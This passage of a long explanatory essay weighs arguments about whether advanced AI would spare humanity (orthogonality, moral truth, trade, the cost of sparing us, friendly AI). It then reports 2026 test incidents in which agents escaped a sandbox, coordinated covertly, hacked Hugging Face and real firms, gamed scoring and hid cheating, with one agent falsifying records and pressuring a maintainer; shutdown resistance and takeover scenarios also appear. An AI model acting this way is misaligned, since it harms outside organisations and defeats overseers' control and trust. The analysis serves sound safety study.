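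Two things weaken this protection. First, even a very short-term goal can give an AI a reason to disable its off switch, as with Russell's robot, which cares only about fetching the next cup of coffee. Second, the faster an agent can gain power, the shorter the horizon over which doing so is worthwhile. If one day of preparation doubled an AI's output, it would produce more overall with any horizon longer than two days. A very capable system might therefore have reason to seize resources over a period too short for a weaker system to benefit.

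Developers could also train long-term goals into a system, either because a customer wants them or by accident. Grace thinks commercial demand may be limited, because people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years. But a company that wants an agent to run a five-year construction project needs one that gives weight to results five years away, which is long enough to make many schemes worthwhile. Grace leaves open whether training on short tasks could produce unintended long-term goals.

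## Would a more intelligent AI be kinder, or spare us anyway?

### Moral insight

Many people expect a machine that reasons far better than we do to behave better too. Someone who reasons well usually reasons well about right and wrong, and knows more about how their actions affect others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung repeats this observation, with Werner Heisenberg as the most striking exception, but rejects the conclusion.

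The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's (2012) claim in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. An agent could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach as readily as to cure a disease. Bostrom allows a few exceptions: a very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

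Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who held that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn that killing is wrong and carry on killing, because it had no desire to avoid doing wrong. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because an agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might plan brilliantly without forming any moral beliefs. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, and that is the ability that would make an AI dangerous.

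Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The word means human intelligence and more of it when people claim that a superintelligence would escape our control, but only skill at pursuing a fixed goal when they claim that it could have any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that human intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals. A person brought up to count sand could wonder whether it was worth doing and stop, and a mind that surpasses us at everything should be able to do the same. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go would realise that it cannot win once someone switches it off, and might even rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but would never realise that killing everyone would be bad.

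In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answers that the machine could certainly consider the thought but would need some standard to judge it by. A paperclip maximiser would judge even the goal of preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips it led to, so it would nearly always keep its own goal. Häggström can think of exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might offer to build and maintain a mountain of paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. He concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else.

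The assumption would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent had to discover and obey. This requires more than moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Häggström points out that the AI must also be able to discover these truths, and that knowing them must make it act on them. The last condition is a strong form of motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines the ordinary form as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and at least a minimal motivation to act on it. The ordinary form would give us little protection, since a stronger motivation can outweigh a minimal one.

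Philosophers disagree about most of this. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% rejected it or leaned against it. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

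Dung also argues that internalism would not protect us even if it were true. Most internalists accept that there could be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives sound moral advice but feels no inclination to follow any of it. They deny only that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong, because they think a moral judgement must motivate the person who makes it at least a little. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could call killing wrong and still kill everyone, and internalists would conclude only that it had misused the word "wrong".

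Even an AI that did obey the moral truth might not spare us. Bostrom has considered the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. A superintelligence that acted on this would convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best design. Häggström recounts Bostrom's suggested compromise, in which the AI would set aside the Milky Way for us and use the other hundred billion galaxies to produce pleasure.

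The replies so far show that intelligence does not guarantee kindness. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly objects that people go from this modest point to the claim that a hostile AI is likely. Bostrom argued that strange goals are possible, and a sceptic can accept that while expecting real systems to turn out well. The philosopher Peter Railton offers one reason for that expectation. He suspects that the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations have a common origin, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers might find it hard to build a highly intelligent system without moral sensitivity.

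Dung replies that moral sensitivity is different from wanting to do right. He adds that developers can already train systems to excel at pursuing almost any reward, including game-playing programs that circle endlessly to collect points. But he admits that nobody knows whether developers would have the same freedom with a system able to do a wide range of difficult work. Häggström thinks the possibility of compelling moral truths lowers the risk somewhat. He puts the chance of an AI existential catastrophe within a century at roughly 10%.

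### Values learned from human text

Training may be a better reason for hope than moral philosophy. A model that learns to predict human writing must learn a lot about what people care about. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the AI company Anthropic's research blog, proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. If this is right, people can predict a lot about an AI assistant from the sort of character it resembles. Developers could also influence that character by adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

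Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are fragile, so an approximate copy would not be good enough. An AI whose values left out boredom, for example, might fill the future with a single perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace thinks this is the wrong kind of mistake to worry about. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. But image models learn from examples and almost never leave out a nose, so she expects only small errors in learned values. She cannot think of a value system only slightly different from a human one that would still be a disaster. Her nearest attempt is an AI that takes our inaction to mean we like things as they are, and therefore crushes every effort to improve them.

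It is also unclear how closely an AI would have to copy human values. Values differ between people, and Grace adds that even one person might reach different values by reflecting under different circumstances. Society even copes with cruel people, most of whom behave tolerably because they fear the consequences of cruelty. She expects that such fear would restrain an advanced AI under fewer of its possible goals, since it would have less to fear from us.

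The comparison with faces has two weaknesses. The first is that knowing what people value differs from valuing it, as with GPT-4o's answer about curing cancer. A con artist, for example, has to understand very well what his victims want. If Marks and colleagues are right, this gap may be smaller than it sounds, because later training would select for a character that behaves kindly as well as for the knowledge. But further training that rewarded results might change that character, and only tests of models' behaviour can show whether it does.

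The other weakness is in how the system uses the values it has learned. An image model produces typical faces, whereas a powerful planner may search for the best outcome it can find. Suppose a model rates a million plans by how much people would like the results, and its only mistake is to give one terrible plan the highest rating. A system that picks at random from the thousand best-rated plans will choose the terrible one once in a thousand tries on average, while a system that always picks the highest-rated plan will choose it every time. Searching harder therefore makes small errors in the learned values more dangerous, even if the number of errors stays the same.

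Grace's argument is therefore strongest for systems that stay close to the behaviour people have shown them, and weaker for anything like a utility maximiser. Still, a model trained on human writing starts with goals much closer to ours than randomly chosen goals would be, and people who expect catastrophe have to explain what would make those goals diverge from ours.

### Would it pay to trade with us?

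Even a selfish AI might find people useful. Suppose that in a day an AI can make 100 computer chips or 100 sacks of grain, while a person can make one chip or five sacks. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole chip for each sack of grain it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a chip. If the person grows grain and trades each sack to the AI for half a chip, both end up better off than if they had made everything themselves. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a rich country gains from trading with a poor one that is less productive at everything.

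This calculation assumes that the person still has a field. Suppose that the land that supports one person yields the AI 10 units through trade. The AI could instead get 50 units by using the land directly, and seizing it would use up 5, leaving 45. The AI does better by taking the land, even though trade would benefit both sides. It would prefer to trade only if seizure used up more than 40 units. Comparative advantage shows that both parties can gain from trade, but it doesn't show that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking what the weaker one has.

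Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but Soares (2023) notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that many of those left are alive because people like horses. He thinks cows have done better because nobody can yet turn the materials in a cow into something more useful than a cow. He expects that a sufficiently capable AI will be able to do this with humans, and that it will then take us apart and build better trading partners from the same atoms.

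A sceptic can reply that seizing land from people is dangerous, as Zador said of attacking them. Suppose the AI would lose 200 units if it failed, on top of the 5 it loses either way. With a 0.8 chance of success, its expected gain is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 5 = −5, and trade is the better choice. With a 0.95 chance, the expected gain rises to 32.5, and attacking is better. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance of success exceeds 0.86. Bengio makes the same point without numbers in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that deals between people or countries hold only while neither side can be confident enough of defeating the other, and he doubts that this would be true of a superintelligence and us. The trade argument is therefore a good reason to expect cooperation from AI systems that still depend on human workers, power stations and chip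 factories, but it weakens as that dependence decreases.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes that humans and AI systems make a social contract that benefits both, before AI surpasses us. She argues that developers currently tell their models to accept human values or face destruction, which gives any model with goals of its own a reason to deceive them. She expects this to lead to a hostile takeover. One of her reasons for a contract is that developers cannot keep their advantage over systems that surpass them in speed and intelligence. That is also a serious problem for the contract, since people would need a way to hold the AI to it after losing their advantage.

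Bostrom describes one way an agent might keep its promises even after no one can enforce them. An agent that wants others to trust it could make keeping its earlier promises one of its final goals, and let them check that it had done so. An AI that had really made this change would leave us our land even after it could safely take it. But people would need to understand an AI's goals well enough to tell a real change from a pretended one, and if they could do that, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

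### The price of sparing us

The difference between 45 units and 10 matters less if the AI is very rich. It gives up 35 units by leaving the person alone, which is one trillionth of its wealth if it owns 35 trillion units. An AI with even a very slight preference for our survival might readily give that up.

Soares's post is about an AI with no such preference, which he thinks would kill us because living things contain energy it could use. It might also build a shell of collectors around the sun, which would freeze the Earth. People often reply that there is far more energy elsewhere in space, but Soares points out that the AI could take that energy and Earth's too, provided that each source yields more energy than collecting it uses. He adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. He believes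 that creating an AI that cares about us a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Christiano replied in the comments on the post, estimating that killing us would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. The main drawback of sparing us would be the delay from keeping the Earth habitable during rapid industrialisation, which he guessed would be closer to a month than a year. Even a very slight preference for or against our survival would then matter more than the resources. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and thinks Soares is far too confident that none of them would happen.

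He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, where he took Soares's view to imply something like 99%. He expected most of the danger to come from conflict. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to a society of AIs as a whole, but it could decide a war between two of them, so neither would slow down to keep us alive. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people because it had no other safe way to win. And some AIs might dislike us or have plans for the Earth in particular. Another commenter replied to Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence that several AI guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

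Soares granted that an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something like humans, but he expected it to replace us with something that suited its taste better. He suggested that people who set out to preserve nature might similarly end up redesigning it to stop animals from suffering. He also expected one AI to win quickly, so he gave less weight to long wars over resources. He and Christiano disagree mostly about what an AI with slight concern would care about. Christiano's figures show that protecting us would take few resources, but Soares replies that an AI could use the same resources for something that only resembles us.

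In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that an AI would find us fascinating or keep us as a piece of its history. They doubt that a superintelligence would need curiosity to learn, since chess programs win without loving the game. If it did have something like curiosity, it could probably use the same matter to build minds more interesting than ours. An AI that valued its history might be content with a digital record of us. The most plausible story they know in which people live on is that distant aliens buy a copy of this record and run it for their own purposes. Christiano's point about resources applies here too, since an AI with a billion other planets could leave us the Earth even if we were not its most interesting use. But a recording would take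 even fewer resources, and curiosity alone gives an AI no reason to prefer keeping us alive.

Whether humanity survives is a separate question from whether it controls the future. One commenter told Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies. On that view, it would be misleading to tell people they will almost certainly die if in fact they will probably lose power and may live. Soares thought people would change their minds if they reflected. He regards whether humanity gets a small refuge as minor compared with the loss of everything else it might have built. Christiano said he cares about having an excellent and flourishing civilisation as well as about whether we literally die.

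If Christiano is right, an AI takeover is much less likely to cause extinction than MIRI claims. But a takeover would be no less likely to happen, and if the survivors could never regain a say in what happened outside their reserve, that would still be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense.

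## How have AI systems behaved so far?

Thorstad argues that an agent that would find power useful may still not pursue it if it also cares about people or rules. Grace hopes that models will learn such concerns from human examples. Observing how models behave can help show whether they do. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of real organisations during tests, and investigators have since published parts of what the models wrote while doing it. Frontier models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they act. It is the closest thing we have to a record of a model's motives, although a model can act for reasons that never appear in it.

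### Refusing to shut down

The test most like Russell's coffee robot example checks whether a model lets people switch it off. An opinion piece in Common Dreams cites research in which some models subverted shutdown 97% of the time, even after being told not to. This result shows that a plain instruction can fail, but not why the models resisted. They might have been protecting themselves, or training might have taught them to finish whatever they start. Repeating the test after a model has finished its work would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that resisted only to complete its task would no longer have a reason to.

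The piece also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. He says AI systems have no "underlying motivations", but he expects an AI trained to act like a human to try to preserve itself too. On this view, a model could resist shutdown by imitating people and the characters they write about, who usually try to stay alive.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 show much more about how AI agents behave, because hundreds of them took part and most of their reasoning survives. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face,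 a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live system and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI then let three researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

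The incident began when one agent worked out that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not give it the hidden data. It posted a request for ideas, and within hours other agents had found a way to calculate the correct answer to every task without doing any of them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have submitted these answers and received full marks, but held back because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an AI judge would check their transcripts and disqualify any answer reached by the wrong route. OpenAI had not set up such a judge, but the agents spent the next few days trying to deceive the one they expected. They broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how it worked.

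Wijk and colleagues looked at the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in credentials and shared infrastructure. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. OpenAI's report instead emphasizes agents that looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found the two motives hard to tell apart, and both served the goal of passing the test, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

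These numbers may be unreliable. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had most of them read by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. But staff at Hugging Face, the target of the break-in, came to a similar view. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the company's technical post-mortem, said that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

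The agents' interest in credentials and infrastructure is most relevant to instrumental convergence. Agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, looking for anything useful they could share. Over the week they gained freer access to the internet, built tools for each other, and obtained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems. Their tasks didn't call for any of this, but it could help with almost any plan for cheating. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents would gather resources because resources are useful for many different goals.

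They also predicted that agents would try to survive, but the agents' behavior here suggests otherwise. Many of the board's experiments needed a volunteer that would ruin its own chances. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. One that still had a very large budget worried about giving it up, and others urged it on until it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Several of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their score, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Even so, an agent that valued survival for its own sake would have hesitated longer. This episode doesn't support Hinton's remark that AI agents want to survive "like we do."

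### Did the agents know it was wrong?

The instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents understood this. In the transcripts they sampled, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, and one noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Yet of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined it, some only briefly.

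One agent, however, judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It left them running because it saw serious ethical risks in interfering with them, but it kept exploring the company's systems with stolen credentials. A third agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first proposed the idea on the message board. A fourth vetoed it, saying that writing to a real researcher from a hacked account would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the third agent did not send the email.

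So the models did have some concern for outsiders, as people who expect AI to learn values from human text would predict. That concern affected how the agents carried out the attack, but very rarely whether they took part. Most of these agents gave less weight to the harm to Hugging Face than to a slim chance of a better score. One of them explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

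Peers matter because the usual argument that conscience would restrain an AI is about a single agent. On the message board, an agent that hesitated could see hundreds of others continuing. Some agents also treated the board as an authority and reported problems to it. None alerted a human, and in all the transcripts the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it. One of these decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

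### What training had rewarded

Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI investigated this itself and attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the hidden original and submitted the copy. The scoring program gave it full credit, so the training algorithm strengthened whatever had led it to do this. In another task, an agent had to set a particular time on a post on a mock social media site, but the site had no function for doing so. The agent took control of the machine running the site, changed the time there and also earned a reward.

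OpenAI reviewed the records and found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common during training. The message board's history went back at least to May, when an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it found that in rare cases training had also reinforced their habit of improvising another way to communicate when that tool was switched off.

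Impossible tasks then brought out these habits. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. The developers had wanted persistence because hard problems need it, but a persistent agent that cannot succeed honestly has a lot of time to look for other ways.

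After the event, OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and ran it with and without the instructions and software that accompany its models in ChatGPT. Including them could reduce the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. This is the best evidence so far that the system ordinary customers use behaves much better than the one that attacked Hugging Face. The reduction is less reassuring for a system used on a vast scale, because a fall from 5% to 0.05%, for example, would still leave 500 attacks in a million runs.

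### The sceptical reading

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying who claim no expertise in AI, take all this as a reason for calm. They accept that the agents broke their instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating. But the models had learned these tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned a reward. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and nearly unlimited computing budgets, put them in a badly secured environment, and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They compare such tests to test flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits to find out where it fails. They argue that people have drawn conclusions about catastrophe that go far beyond the test conditions.

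Their account of the causes agrees with OpenAI's, but it is less clear why those causes should be reassuring. Nobody at OpenAI meant to teach a model to rob another company's servers, yet the model learned to do so in training. The case for AI risk relies on such gaps between what developers intend and what models learn, and does not require AI to have a will of its own. The comparison with test flights is also awkward because the damage here fell on a company that had not agreed to the test.

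The writers also call "misalignment" an incoherent idea, because people apply it both to a model that obeys an order to design a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an order not to hack. People do use the word loosely, but the agents in July were misaligned by anyone's standard. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI itself uses the word for what its models did.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they write that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Every well-known incident of the summer came from a test. But they go too far when they describe the models involved as still in training, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market and was tested without its cybersecurity filters. The Decoder reports that METR has also documented dozens of less serious incidents across all the major AI companies.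 METR wants companies to log such cases and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives.

### Three break-ins by Claude

After OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The break-ins affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

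An important difference from OpenAI's set-up was that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. The task was to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information, and the instructions set no limits on where to look. A model that came upon a real server therefore had some reason to think it was part of the simulation. The three models involved reacted differently as signs built up that the targets were real.

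Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. This happened in four runs. In all four, the model recognised at some point that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

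Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials collected there to get further into the company's network. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that such an attack would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, though they were genuine, and it took the computer's date, in 2026, as proof that the environment was fake.

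The third model, an internal one that Anthropic was testing, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Its explanation fits the third model well but not Opus 4.7, which did not stop even though it understood the situation correctly. The most interesting case is Mythos 5, which started with the right conclusion and then, on poor evidence, replaced it with one that allowed it to continue. This could be an honest mistake, or it could be a learned tendency to find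 reasons for carrying on with a task. Fixing only the false instruction would leave such a tendency in place.

### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had its own incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges using seven models, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI counted 19 actions outside the intended scope, across 10 of the attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

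In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. It pressured reviewers and their AI coding tools, according to a CNN account summarised in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. When someone questioned its actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under another identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

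Mythos 5 went further than the agents Wijk and colleagues described at OpenAI, because it tried to influence a particular person and adapted when that person became suspicious. The OpenAI agents put most of their effort into fooling automatic checks. The clearest signs that they intended to mislead people were a few harmless-sounding descriptions they attached to malicious files.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gives models access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters to learn what they could do in the wrong hands. AISI conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI listed five possible contributing factors, including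 that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its model's two actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt prohibited.

AISI's ten runs in 122 is a rate of about 8%, while Anthropic's six in 141,006 is about 0.004%. We can infer little from this gap about how dangerous the models are, because AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet and counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, which were possible only when the set-up was faulty. Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who wondered whether the companies had staged their incidents to advertise their products. This suspicion is less plausible for AISI's findings, because AISI has no model to sell.

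### Four explanations

People who discuss these events tend to attribute them to a lasting goal, reward hacking, role-play or a faulty test. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about what the same models would do in other situations.

A model with a lasting goal would carry it from one task to the next and hide it when hiding helped. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the worst version as a treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it is capable enough. If the agents at OpenAI had been like this, one would expect them to pursue the same aim in unrelated work, carefully deceive the staff, and keep their access after it had stopped being useful for the test. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, which could look like an attempt to keep access because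 an account can outlast the agent that made it, but such an account would also help the next agent with the next ExploitGym task. And when one of the main coordinators on the message board learned that Hugging Face's systems probably had no link to its target program, it seemed to lose interest in them.

A hidden goal is hard to rule out, because a careful agent would not write it down. But the agents discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, apparently assuming that the scoring program would not read it. If they shared a hidden purpose in the attack, some trace of it would probably have turned up in the roughly 1,300 transcripts, unless GPT-5.6 Sol missed it or concealed it.

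If reward hacking is the cause, agents should misbehave in ways that serve their scores, with little regard for anyone outside the test. They should do so most often when the honest route is blocked, and more often if training rewards it. This matches what happened at OpenAI, including the agents' attempts to fool a judge they expected but that did not exist. The volunteers that gave up their own scores are harder to explain. OpenAI's finding that training had also reinforced cooperation partly explains their behavior, as does their belief that they had already failed. Reward hacking explains less about the Claude incidents, in which the models were trying to complete their assigned task but misjudged where it ended.

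On the role-play account, a model behaves as the character in its situation would, so its conduct should change when the story changes, even if the reward stays the same. This is close to what Marks and colleagues propose about trained characters. The account fits Anthropic's internal test model well, since that model played the attacker until it decided that the game was over. It also fits Mythos 5, if Mythos 5 believed its own argument about the simulation. The agents at OpenAI cannot have been playing authorised testers, since they wrote that they had no authorisation, but they may have been playing a different character. An agent that finds a crowd of others in its position, calls them a "collective" and sacrifices itself for them is behaving like a character in many stories. An experiment that kept the task and the reward the same and changed only the surroundings would settle the question,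 but nobody has run one yet.

If faulty test design explains the misconduct, it should disappear once developers repair the tasks, seal the network and spell out the rules. Each incident involved such a fault, and the hundredfold drop in OpenAI's comparison supports this explanation. But the drop supports the role-play explanation equally well, because the instructions in ChatGPT also tell a model what sort of assistant it is supposed to be. Bad design explains how the agents got the opportunity to misbehave, but not why most of them took it when one agent, in the same conditions and with the same information, refused. Customers will also keep giving agents impossible requests, broken tools and vague instructions, mostly outside tests.

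The best-supported explanation for the behavior of OpenAI's agents is reward hacking triggered by impossible tasks. It seems that the Claude models had a false belief about their surroundings and were not ready enough to stop when it became doubtful. All of the incidents can be explained without assuming that the model had a lasting goal of its own, so they do not prove that AI systems already want power.

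### Does the difference matter to those harmed?

Hugging Face had to remove the intruders and replace the credentials regardless of the agents' motives.

If reward hacking caused this behavior, developers can look for the tasks that reward cheating and fix them, and each fix should help. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has found, though some still slip through as tasks and models become more complex. If instead a model had a lasting goal and understood its situation, the same fixes might teach it to behave only while it was being scored.

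Agents with short-term goals can still sustain a long project together. Each agent on the message board cared about little beyond one test, but their joint project outlasted many of their runs. This is a way around Grace's argument about short-term goals, which implies that a reward hacker should also be less ambitious because it has no use for anything beyond the score. The agent that started the board had a limited budget. When it met a newcomer with the same task and far more time, it handed over its notes, and the newcomer went on to direct work by hundreds of others. The project ended when a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, six days later.

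Nobody knows how much worse the agents would have been willing to do, a question Wijk and colleagues had agreed to leave out. The agent that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines didn't, which is some evidence of a limit, but deleting them would not have helped it pass the test. A limit matters most when crossing it would bring the agent closer to its goal, and most of the agents crossed the limits that stood in their way that week.

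## Could a friendly AI be built first?

The people who first wrote about friendly AI were among the earliest to warn that machines might destroy humanity. They described making AI friendly as a research problem that had to be solved in time. People who use the idea as an objection to AI risk assume that this problem will be solved in time.

### From research problem to business plan

The term "friendly AI" goes back to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which describes the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains why one such system might be enough. He sorts ways of reducing the risk by how many people have to cooperate. Getting every AI developer to do something is practically impossible, and getting most of them to do it takes decades, but a single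 well-funded team can act alone. One team's friendly AI would be enough if the outcome for everyone depends mainly on which mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence, such as the ability to keep improving itself.

Yudkowsky calls this a first-mover effect and gives humans as an example. We were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees in evolutionary terms, yet we ended up with practically all the technology. For AI, he imagined a system that works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made ones by courier and uses them to build molecular machinery, all in about a week. In that scenario, a rival a month behind would have no time to respond.

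If he is right, somebody has to build a friendly AI successfully only once, but it has to work on the first attempt and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. A harmless AI would not be enough if it were too weak to stop others from building dangerous systems, because people would keep building AIs until one caused a catastrophe. A friendly AI far enough ahead of its rivals could become the world's single top decision-maker, an arrangement Bostrom calls a singleton.

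Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, argue that a careful team that confined its AI might only delay the danger, because other teams would probably be close behind and might be less careful. They add that the first team might pull ahead suddenly. If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves hard to find, the team that finds it could run an enormous number of copies at once on existing machines.

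This reasoning later helped to justify founding AI companies. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. The argument is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful people should be among those building it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises Scott Alexander's version, in which criticism of AI companies mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful of them, and "the reckless ones will get there first". People make the same argument about countries. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who encountered the view at West Point, the US Army's academy, that stopping AI research at home would hand the technology to a foreign power.

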